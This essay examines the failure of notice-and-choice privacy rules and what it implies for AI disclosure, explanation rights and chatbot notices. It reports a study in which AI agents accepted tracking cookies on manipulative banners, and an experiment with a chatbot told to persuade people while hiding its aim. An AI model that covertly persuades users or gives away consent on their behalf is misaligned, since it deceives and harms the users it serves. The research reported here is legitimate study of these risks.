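# The failure of notice-and-choice privacy rules and what it implies for AI disclosure and consent

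## Privacy notices: where they came from and whether they inform people

Notice-and-choice, also called notice-and-consent, is a model of privacy regulation in which a company publishes what it does with personal data, and the law treats people as having agreed if they accept the terms, keep using the service or fail to opt out. Most people encounter it as a small link to a privacy policy next to a sign-up button. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019), a philosophical defence of notices without consent, calls it the dominant legal approach to information privacy. Susser says the US version lets businesses do what they want with user information as long as they tell users first and the users choose to proceed.

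Like notice-and-choice privacy rules, some rules for artificial intelligence (AI) require a company to tell people something or ask their permission. Critics of such rules point to the record of privacy notices. They argue that notices do not inform people, and that individual choice would not protect even well-informed people, which is part of what the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the consent dilemma. They conclude that AI disclosure and consent duties share both faults, and that the law should therefore rely more on duties that bind companies whatever the user has read or clicked. Someone can accept one of these steps and reject another. For instance, if notices fail only because companies write them badly, the remedy might be better notices.

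### How a longer list of principles shrank

The notice-and-choice model descends from a much stricter proposal. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which set out five principles for computerised records. No record-keeping system must be secret. People must be able to find out what their records hold and how organisations use them. Organisations must get a person's consent before using data collected for one purpose for another. People must be able to correct their records. Whoever holds the data must make sure it is reliable and take precautions against misuse.

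These became known as the Fair Information Practice Principles. The committee wanted them in a statute, with criminal penalties and civil remedies for violations. It saw nothing inherently unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, but it thought both parties should help set the terms.

Seven years later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, expanded the list to eight. The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) call for limits on data collection, for data to be relevant and accurate, and for its purposes to be specified by the time it is collected. Consent appears mostly as one of the grounds on which a data holder may go beyond the stated purpose.

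The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought the principles to the commercial internet. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998), an FTC report to Congress, condensed the earlier codes into five headings: notice, choice, access, integrity and security, and enforcement. It dropped the general limit on collection and put notice first as "the most fundamental principle", arguing that choice, access and redress mean little to people who don't know about a company's practices. Only 14% of the commercial sites in the report's random sample gave any notice, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

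(Later accounts sometimes garble this. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, write that the FTC adopted its five principles in 1973. That date belongs to HEW, as FTC staff acknowledged in their report on a 1996 workshop, *Public Workshop on Consumer Privacy on the Global Information Infrastructure*. McDonald and Cranor also give 14% as the share of sites with "comprehensive" notice.)

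The FTC's follow-up report, *Privacy Online* (2000), found that 88% of a random sample of busy websites posted some privacy disclosure. But only 20% of the sites that collected identifying information implemented, at least in part, all four of the FTC's principles at the time (notice, choice, access and security), and 41% met the standard for notice and choice alone. A majority of the commissioners concluded that self-regulation had fallen short and asked Congress to make all four compulsory.

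The vote was 3–2. Leary argued in *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary* that clear and conspicuous notice alone should be enough in most cases. Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* and objected to the retreat from self-regulation. Congress did not pass the law, and Susser wrote in 2019 that the United States still had no overarching data privacy statute.

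That left the FTC with its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. It could treat a broken privacy promise as deception, but it told Congress that, except for children's sites, it could not require companies to publish a privacy policy or follow the principles. Its power over unfairness went a little further. McDonald and Cranor describe a case against Cartmanager, a shopping-cart software supplier with no privacy policy of its own, which rented out customer lists that its client shops had promised not to sell. For the most part, though, the FTC could enforce only what a company had chosen to write, so a company could avoid breaking a promise by publishing no policy, or one vague or permissive enough to follow easily.

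The FTC's survey found that many policies reserved a right to change the company's practices and urged consumers to check back often. Some sites obtained "consent" through a pre-ticked box at the end of a registration form. Twenty-five years later, *Three Systemic Problems With the Privacy Notice Ecosystem* (2026) makes much the same diagnosis, that companies use one document both to inform users and to protect themselves legally, and that the legal purpose consistently takes priority.

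### What it would cost to read them

McDonald and Cranor asked what would happen if Americans did what the model expects of them. They measured the privacy policies of the 75 most popular websites and took 2,514 words as the typical length. At 250 words a minute, that is ten minutes a policy. They then estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year:

1,462 sites × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year

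That comes to 40 minutes a day. Their low and high assumptions give 181 and 304 hours.

Since few people read privacy policies word for word, McDonald and Cranor also ran an online study in which 212 people looked for answers in one of six policies. Finding the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines, took about 6.3 minutes. At that rate, skimming policies would still take 154 hours a year. Answering all five questions took much longer, with medians of 18 to 26 minutes depending on the policy, so the ten-minute estimate for reading a policy doesn't include the extra time needed to understand it.

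People often quote this result as "200 hours" because McDonald and Cranor's conclusion gives 201 hours a year, worth $3,534 a person. The 201 appears to be a mistake, since their table lists 244 hours and the dollar figure matches only that number. They price time at $35.86 an hour for 467 sites visited at work and $4.48 an hour for 995 visited at home, which yields $3,534 if each policy takes ten minutes to read. Their national total, $781 billion a year against an online advertising market of about $21 billion, is less reliable because nearly four-fifths of it comes from time at work, which they value at twice the average wage.

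The count of sites visited per year is also uncertain. The audience-measurement firm Nielsen had weekly and monthly figures but no annual ones, so McDonald and Cranor multiplied the monthly count by twelve and cut the result by roughly 30%, the overlap they had calculated between the sites visited in one week and the next. It is unclear whether months overlap as much as weeks do, though they call the assumption a reasonable starting point. They also applied the length of 75 very popular sites' policies to all 1,462 sites, many of which probably had shorter policies or none.

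A more basic objection, which McDonald and Cranor acknowledge, is that nobody needs to read every policy. Someone who worries only about credit card fraud can ignore sites that never ask for a card, and sites under common ownership may share a policy. They add that comparing rival sites, as the FTC's vision required, might double the time. But the policies most worth reading are the ones with surprising terms, and a person cannot identify those without reading them. Even a tenth of the estimate would be 24 hours a year. The estimate works best as a test of the notice-and-choice model taken literally, not as a measure of a burden people actually bear, because almost nobody reads privacy policies.

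### What people do instead

Studies have found fairly consistently that few people open privacy policies or terms of service. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked more than 48,000 users of software companies' sites in 2007, and fewer than 0.2% opened the terms of service. Groom and Calo built a fake search engine, and none of their 120 participants clicked the link to its privacy policy. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) cites both results in its literature review. It reports the second of two experiments with an invented social network called NameDrop.

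In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 students sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The sign-up page used a clickwrap, which let students accept the privacy policy with one click without opening it, and 74% did so. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. All the students then saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% accepted the terms, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed the planted clauses.

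The 98% appears to include every student who didn't mention the child clause. Nine did, according to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), an account from the university of one of the researchers. A student who noticed the clause but accepted the terms and didn't mention it, thinking it was a joke that no court would enforce, would be counted as having missed it. So might some of the 7% who refused the terms, who spent 90 seconds longer on them than the students who accepted. The true share who overlooked the clause is probably somewhat lower than 98%, but given the short reading times, it can't be much lower.

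The 74% is also not a reliable measure of what the same students do at home, because they heard that their university had been asked to evaluate NameDrop. That gave them a reason to be less careful, since an institution they trusted seemed to be dealing with the company and they were completing a task for it rather than choosing a service for themselves. It could also have made them more careful, since evaluators ought to look closely.

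In a later experiment, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited 500 paid survey-panel members aged 50 and over, and this time the invitation to a "pre-launch evaluation" came from NameDrop itself. The results barely changed. 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms under which they owed the company a kidney. Four people raised the kidney clause as a concern. Because the age group, payment and framing all changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the university's name, but it makes that name an unlikely explanation for the skipping. The participants were still evaluators with little at stake. The tracking of ordinary software users is a better check on whether that explains the results, and those users read even less.

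People's own reports are a poor guide to whether they read privacy policies. In one study, older participants said they had spent more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's and Instagram's policies when they joined.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that long texts behind a link inform almost nobody, but they provide less evidence about other kinds of notice. In an experiment by Steinfeld, also in the 2022 review, almost 80% of the people given a checkbox and a link never opened the policy, while those shown the 451-word text directly spent close to a minute on it.

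### Whether better notices would help

Shortening a long privacy notice can make it easier to read but less accurate. The FTC noted this tension as early as 2000 and proposed a summary with the details underneath.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), argued that simplifying privacy notices does not resolve the conflict between completeness and clarity, which she called the transparency paradox. People will not understand, and probably will not read, a notice that covers every flow of data with its conditions and exceptions. A plain summary is readable, but it leaves out the details that decide whether a practice is acceptable, such as which partners receive the data, what they have promised, and what they combine it with. For example, "We share information with trusted partners" is clear but leaves out all of these details. Nissenbaum also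 doubted that a complete notice could be written. In a passage that Susser quotes, she estimates that only "a handful of deep experts" could piece together a full account, which would soon be out of date as firms and contracts were added.

The paradox gets worse as data practices get more complicated. A company that keeps data on the user's own device and passes it to no one can describe that truthfully in a sentence. The paradox becomes a problem when data travels through a long chain of firms, and the cause is mainly the structure of the business and only secondarily the drafting of the notice. Rules that simplified the practices would make short, honest notices possible.

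In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider extend the criticism well beyond privacy to legal duties to inform in many fields, including loans, medical consent and the warnings that police read to suspects. They argue that when people face hard and unfamiliar decisions, lawmakers keep requiring that they be given more information, and that this keeps failing, partly because there is too much of it. A single disclosure overloads people with more than they can absorb and weigh, so each added fact makes the others easier to miss. Disclosures also accumulate, and people meet so many in a day that they could not attend to them all even if each were good.

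The accumulation of notices is the harder of the two problems to fix. Even if every privacy policy could be read in one minute, reading them all would take about 24 hours a year at McDonald and Cranor's estimate of 1,462 sites. Individual lawmakers have little reason to hold back from requiring another notice, since each one seems a small burden on its own, though it leaves people with less attention for the rest.

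Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, thinks the sceptics have generalised from one bad format, because most of the evidence concerns written text. His *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012) proposes "visceral" notice, which changes what a person experiences instead of describing a practice in words. For example, people nearby learn from the shutter sound of a phone camera that someone is taking a picture, without having to read anything. A site could likewise show visitors the data it holds on them. This is a good answer to the problem of unread text, but a weaker one to Nissenbaum, because a shutter sound can't convey who will buy the photograph next year. Visceral notice suits simple facts about the present, but much of what people would want to know about their data is complicated and concerns the future.

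Software could also read privacy policies for people. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 standard, let websites publish policies in a form that a browser could check against the user's settings. Cranor, who led the group that developed it, explains in a later column in Communications of the ACM that P3P never caught on because companies had no incentive to adopt it and no one enforced it. In 2010 it emerged that thousands of sites had circumvented browsers' P3P controls, but no regulator stepped in. Cranor concludes that notice and choice has largely failed as a regime but is worth keeping as one tool, provided that the law sets a baseline and makes automated signals binding.

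*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares eighteen disclosure policies and finds that the effective ones fit into the existing routines of both the people who use the information and the organisations that disclose it. People get the information when they are making a decision, in a form that lets them compare options, and they have a real alternative. The organisation notices when their choices change and has reason to improve. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window has most of these features, since customers see a single letter at the door and there is another restaurant down the street.

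A typical privacy policy meets almost none of these conditions. It appears when people sign up, but it is hard to compare with other policies, and there is often no alternative service (McDonald and Cranor note that Wikipedia has no direct substitute). Where the conditions do hold, people seem to respond. McDonald and Cranor cite an experiment with Privacy Finder, a search engine that marked each result with an icon showing how well the site's policy matched the user's preferences. Shoppers in the experiment paid a premium to buy from the more protective sites. So the apparent indifference in the NameDrop studies need not mean that people don't care. But the FTC's powers never required anyone to provide anything close to comparable ratings for competing shops.

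Susser's reply makes more concessions than any of these. Susser accepts that consent in this form is worthless and wants substantive rules in its place, but denies that notice must be abandoned too. Consent requires a very high level of understanding because the person who consents usually waives rights and takes on responsibility for what follows. Other uses of a notice require much less. For example, a user of a cloud storage service who learns that it sends documents to outside firms can become suspicious and ask questions without understanding the whole arrangement. Susser observes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider never consider that disclosure might have an aim other than preparing people to decide.

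Notices can also help people who never open them, because others can use the notices to act on their behalf. In its deception cases, the FTC already holds companies to notices that hardly any of their customers have read.

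## Consent to data use: the case against it and the test of cookie banners

Someone who has read and understood a privacy notice still has to decide whether to agree to it. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2012) argued that people mostly make this decision badly, and that even a careful person often could not make it well. Under what Solove calls privacy self-management, the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. Their consent then makes nearly any use legitimate. Solove considers self-management a necessary part of privacy law, but thinks lawmakers rely on it for far more than it can do.

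### Solove's argument

Part of the argument is about how people think. The reading studies suggest that most people don't know what they are agreeing to, and those who do know may still choose poorly. A small risk of harm in five years is harder to value than a discount today, and the layout of a page can influence the choice. Better notices, education and fairer design might help with all of these problems.

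They would do much less about the structural problems, which even a well-informed, rational person could not overcome. One of these is scale, because a person could carefully manage their dealings with one company, but too many companies collect data for anyone to do this with each. McDonald and Cranor's estimate of 244 hours a year covers only the time spent reading privacy policies.

Another problem with consent is aggregation. Many privacy harms arise when someone combines data that different companies gathered over a long period. Suppose a woman lets a supermarket record her purchases, a map app record her journeys and a health forum record which threads she opens. Each company learns little, but a broker who buys all three records might work out that she is pregnant before she has told her family. She never decided to disclose her pregnancy, even though each of her three separate decisions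 to share data was reasonable.

She also could not assess the harm when she clicked, because it depended on what later holders would do with the data, and some of them may not have thought of those uses yet. Solove objects that self-management treats privacy as a series of isolated transactions, although the harms build up across them.

This leads to what Solove calls the consent dilemma. Even if consent often means little, having the law decide which uses of data to allow instead denies people a choice even more directly. A patient with a rare disease may want researchers everywhere to have her records, and a ban that protects indifferent patients would stop her. Solove's proposals include accepting that people can manage their privacy only selectively, paying more attention to later uses of data, and adding more substantive rules.

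The dilemma seems weaker in some cases than in others. Banning a use that people "accepted" in a policy they never opened takes away very little freedom they were exercising. A ban takes more from the patient, who has a considered view, but a rule could forbid the use by default and still let her opt in through a deliberate process.

### If an AI assistant read every policy

Suppose an AI assistant could effortlessly read every privacy policy, compare it with what its user wants, and answer on the user's behalf. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a version of this, in which an agent uses a profile of the user to answer routine consent requests and refers unclear or risky ones to them.

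Such an assistant would eliminate the reading time, and with it most of the problem of scale. It would also reduce people's ignorance of what policies contain, though *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns that language models can misinterpret them. People almost never keep a record of everything they have agreed to or refuse a fourth request because of the first three. The assistant could do both, which would partly address the problem of aggregation.

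Whether it would decide well is less clear. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested language models on phone apps' requests for access to things like the camera, contacts or location. They collected 307 short statements of people's privacy preferences and 14,682 decisions on such requests. The models matched the majority's decision on up to 86% of the tasks, but agreed with some individuals only 27% of the time. Giving a model the user's own statement raised agreement to as much as 100% for some people and lowered it for others.

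When the personalised model's decision differed from a user's, the researchers showed the user the model's decision and the reasons for it. Users then preferred the model's choice 49% of the time, perhaps because it corrected their mistakes or perhaps because its reasons persuaded them. Either way, an assistant meant to carry out its user's wishes has to choose between what the user wrote, what the user did and what the user thinks after reading an argument. For requests with no plausible connection to what the app was doing, the model's decision was often safer than the user's, because people tended to grant too much, and an assistant that copied them faithfully would do the same.

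Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps would not try to trick the model, but companies that design banners to steer people would have good reason to try. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models released by early 2025 on three kinds of cookie banner, ten times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted all cookies every time on a footer they could have ignored. GPT-4o ignored the footer but accepted in eight of ten trials when the banner blocked the page. None of the three accepted a banner with blatantly manipulative wording, and none ever opened the detailed settings. These models are now well out of date and the trials were few, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They suggest, though, that an agent with a task to finish may treat a banner as an obstacle, as people do. An agent that resists the tricks that work on people may still fall for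 others, since *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) found that agents and people fall for different ones.

Even a flawless assistant could read only what a company had written. If the policy mentions "trusted partners", the assistant can't determine who they are, what data they already hold or what they will infer in 2030. Assessing harm therefore remains almost as hard, as does the problem of aggregation when data comes from brokers or other people. The assistant also has no more bargaining power than its user. If a service requires acceptance, the assistant can only help the user learn sooner that the terms are bad. If millions of assistants refused, companies might change their terms, but the designers of P3P hoped for something similar and most companies never took part.

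Assistants would also create new flows of data. The profile an assistant needs to answer well is itself a sensitive record. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also points out that a single instruction to an agent can start a chain of actions across several services, so a user who withdraws consent halfway through cannot be sure the withdrawal reaches every service.

### Whether people care

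A sceptic might reply that all this solves a problem people don't have. People say in surveys that they value privacy highly, then give away their data for very little. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and some commentators conclude from people's behaviour that they actually place little value on privacy and that the law should regulate less.

The economist Alessandro Acquisti and others answer that behaviour is a poor measure of how much people value privacy, because people overweight immediate rewards and are strongly influenced by whatever they start with. In one experiment, Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with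 the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. Both groups had the same choice, so neither result can be treated as the single price people put on privacy.

Solove accepts neither side's conclusion. According to the abstract of his *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, which appears in Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, the paradox rests on a mistake in logic. A person who gives a shop an email address is deciding about one risk in one setting, which doesn't contradict their general attitude to privacy. Solove adds that removing the distortions in people's decisions would not help much, because even someone thinking perfectly clearly could rationally give up on managing their privacy with hundreds of companies.

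This is a good argument against the claim that people don't value privacy. It doesn't show that they value it highly, since people can say in a survey that privacy matters without sacrificing anything. If people kept giving up data in many settings where they understood the consequences and had a real alternative, that would be evidence that they cared little about privacy. Few studies of online consent come close to meeting those conditions.

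### What European law requires

The European Union tried a much stricter form of consent than the United States did, and cookie banners are the visible result. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use some of them to track people across sites.

Two EU laws govern consent to cookies. The ePrivacy Directive, from 2002 and tightened in 2009, requires a site to get consent before it uses any cookie that is not strictly necessary for the service the visitor requested, as *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) explains. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence or a failure to opt out is therefore not consent, as *Adtech and Real-Time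 Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) notes. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled out pre-ticked boxes in its 2019 Planet49 judgment. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

On paper, Europe no longer counts continued browsing as consent. The GDPR has other legal grounds for using personal data, but a site can't rely on them to avoid asking about advertising cookies.

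### What websites did

Early studies found that most sites did not comply. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 consent notices and found that 86% offered only a confirmation button and 57% used design to steer visitors towards accepting. In three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, they found that small changes in the notice's position, wording and highlighting had large effects. They estimated that if sites followed the GDPR, with every purpose switched off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party tracking.

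A year later, Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the banners on 680 of the UK's top 10,000 sites, all supplied ready-made by the five most popular consent management platforms. Only 11.8% met a minimal reading of European law. In a separate experiment with 40 people, moving the reject button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample is small, but the effect is large and fits the results from the German site.

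Reject buttons have since become much more common. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries for *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. Their method captured only about half of the banners they found by hand, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

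The newest measurement comes from the UK, which kept the European rules after Brexit but has begun to loosen them. Clarke and Mehrnezhad's crawler reached 2,061 sites in May 2026. Of the 1,058 with a cookie notice, 33% had no direct way to refuse and another 17% made the option to refuse less prominent. They also count a missing notice as a violation, which seems too harsh, since a site that sets only essential cookies doesn't need consent.

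Clicking "reject" may not do anything, either. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite an earlier study of 97,000 EU sites, in which 65.4% of the sites with a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, checked 14,000 sites in Europe, the US and elsewhere and found that cookies often appeared before any choice, or despite a refusal. They also describe newer dark patterns, the interfaces that steer people towards what suits the company. Some sites make consent hard to withdraw. Others charge for refusing: the German television guide hoerzu.de asked for €4, and told visitors who didn't pay that 207 third parties might profile them. (Publishers defend such offers as a fair choice between paying and seeing personalised ads.)

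### What enforcement achieved

On the last day of 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, ruled against Google and Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Singh and colleagues put the fines at $170 million and $68 million. Google redesigned its banner across the EU. Dimova and colleagues found reject buttons on 16% more French sites by March 2022 and on a further 22% by September, although the CNIL's written recommendation two years earlier had produced no similar rise. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million in cases involving cookies.

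The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Across 23 of them, Dimova and colleagues found that the share of banners with a reject option correlated moderately with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42) and more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (r = 0.62). That is the reverse of what happened in France. Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61%, with 15 cases and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases. Countries that care more about privacy may have both more active regulators and more compliant websites. The French timing is better evidence that penalties work, though it comes from one country, and one of the researchers works at the CNIL.

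Complaints also seem to work. The Austrian campaign group noyb complained in May 2021 about 500 sites that used the same banner supplier, and 42% of them had fixed the problems by August.

### The attempt to replace the banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an alternative to the banners in its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have obliged websites to obey a signal from the visitor's browser, so that a person could accept or refuse tracking once. This was similar to P3P, but with legal force. Dimova and colleagues support the idea, partly because regulators would find a standard signal easier to police than thousands of banners.

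The member states rejected it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 deletes the article. The position keeps the consent rule in the ePrivacy Directive, lists six purposes that need no consent, such as measuring an audience, and makes a site wait four months after a refusal before it asks again. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that France and Germany had opposed the browser signal because they feared for the European economy. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, blames lobbying by Google and the tracking industry. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

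### Whether consent failed or enforcement did

Defenders of consent can say that Europe never really tried it. For years most banners broke the rules, many still do, and companies improved when a regulator or campaigner threatened them. On this view, the GDPR standard is sound and the authorities were too slow and too few. The evidence supports much of this, since people's responses to a banner that hides the reject button, or ignores their refusal, don't show how they would use a fair one.

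Even if regulators made every banner comply, consent would not be informed. A visitor to hoerzu.de would see two equal buttons, could refuse for free and would know that the refusal worked. But if she accepted, she would still be agreeing to profiling by 207 companies she has never heard of, with no idea how they might combine what they learn. Solove's structural problems would still apply in full.

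Utz's 0.1% could mean that almost nobody wants tracking, or only that almost nobody bothers to change a setting. High acceptance rates on one-button banners are similarly ambiguous, since people may have clicked just to get to the page. If the 0.1% figure is roughly right, though, properly enforced consent would reduce third-party tracking about as much as a ban would, with the added burden of a banner on every site.

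Weak enforcement therefore seems the better explanation for why people could not refuse, and the limits of consent for why their acceptance means so little. Refusing takes much less knowledge than agreeing, because a person who refuses gives nothing away and can change her mind later. A single refusal set in the browser could therefore have worked, but a single acceptance covering every site would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific and informed.

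## Disclosure about AI: explanations, chatbot notices and content labels

Most AI disclosure rules require a company to explain a decision, identify a chatbot, label a video or describe the data behind a model, but not to obtain anyone's consent. Solove's objections to consent therefore matter less here than the older question, raised about privacy notices, of whether the information reaches anyone who can use it.

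### Explanations of automated decisions

When a bank's software rejects a loan application, an obvious remedy is to give the applicant a right to know why. After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, a short conference paper and a lot of press coverage spread the idea that the law contained such a right. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would help much. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", the mistaken assumption that a right to information gives individuals the power to correct what is wrong.

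Some of their reasons were legal. The relevant GDPR articles cover only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. They also allow for trade secrets, and some of the strongest wording is in the preamble, which is not binding. Other reasons were technical. A machine-learning model combines many variables in ways that nobody wrote down as rules, so an accurate description of it may mean nothing to the person it scored.

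Edwards and Veale also pointed out that GDPR rights belong to individuals, while algorithmic harms typically come from how a system treats groups. A woman who is refused a loan could receive a correct explanation of her own score and still not be able to tell that the model marks women down, because that requires comparing many applicants.

They drew the parallel with consent themselves, fearing a "meaningless transparency" like the "meaningless consent" of privacy law. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), calls the fallacy "an illusion of remedy" and argues that individual rights in privacy law have long put an unreasonable burden on the average person. A right to an explanation adds to that burden, since the person has to find out that software made the decision, ask for an explanation, understand it and act on it.

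Edwards and Veale thought the GDPR's rights to erase data or move it elsewhere might sometimes be more useful than explanations. They put more hope in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's impact and designing it with privacy in mind. They also wanted regulators and campaign groups to review whole systems for accuracy and bias, so that people would not have to dispute decisions one at a time.

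Even so, an explanation has some advantages over a privacy notice. It concerns a decision that has already been made, and the person who receives it has a reason to read it. She only has to spot a mistake, rather than forecast what a chain of companies will do with her data. If her score rests on a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name, one sentence may be enough to show her the error. Edwards and Veale accept that lawyers have long seen transparency as the first step to redress, and a review of their article, posted on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, suggests that the GDPR may impose a version of due process on algorithmic decisions.

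The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data, because people need one to contest an automated decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, but held that handing over a formula would not be. Explaining the effect of different data is close to the "subject-centric" explanations that Edwards and Veale had found promising. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

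The ruling settles several of the legal doubts from 2017, but the case also shows how much persistence it can take to use the right. The Austrian data protection authority had already ordered the agency to explain itself, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the order, so the customer had to go back to court. Few people would do that over €10 a month. An explanation of one person's score also reveals little about how the model treats a group.

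### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Companion chatbots are AI systems designed to keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve US states with companion chatbot laws as of September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

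(An earlier count is confusing. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave the total as twelve in June but named only eleven states, and described Hawaii's bill as still awaiting the governor's signature. The governor has since signed it, so twelve is now correct.)

All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system, and all twelve require reminders during long conversations, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* by Gluck and Fryc (2026). The intervals vary:

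| Reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Washington |
| Every three hours, minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Hourly, minors only | Hawaii |

The trackers disagree about Georgia. MultiState lists a reminder every three hours for everyone, and Gluck and Fryc add an hourly one for minors.

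The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) shows how limited these duties can be. An operator must tell adults that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to AI. It must also repeat this at least every three hours during a continuing conversation and suggest a break.

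The laws also impose duties that don't depend on the user reading a notice. All twelve make companies detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Ten of them, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors, such as measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Connecticut forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if certain harmful interactions are reasonably foreseeable. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

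An earlier version of California's bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have required a reminder every three hours for all users. It would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging people to use them more. The enacted text has a narrower reminder and omits the rule on rewards and encouraging use.

States have since returned to regulating design. A second California law, passed in September 2026, imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). In October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions, starting 1 January 2027. Gluck told the Associated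 Press that some of these categories are broad or undefined, which could make the ban hard to enforce (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

The reminders avoid the best-known faults of a privacy policy, since they are short and clear and appear during the activity they concern. Their likely weakness is that people who open an app to talk to an AI companion already know it is an AI. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion article that the reminders could do harm, because someone who feels isolated and gets comfort from a chatbot may feel more alone each time they read that no person is there. This concern is plausible but is not an experimental finding. The experiments below can't settle it, because they used single, short conversations with people recruited for a study.

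### What a chatbot notice can change

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether notices weaken a chatbot's influence. In July 2026 they asked 1,500 UK adults to rate their views on one of 60 policy issues from 0 to 100. Each person then had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a particular position, and answered the same questions again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the notice differed.

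People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated moved 13.1 points. The shift was 6.3 points in a third group, who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

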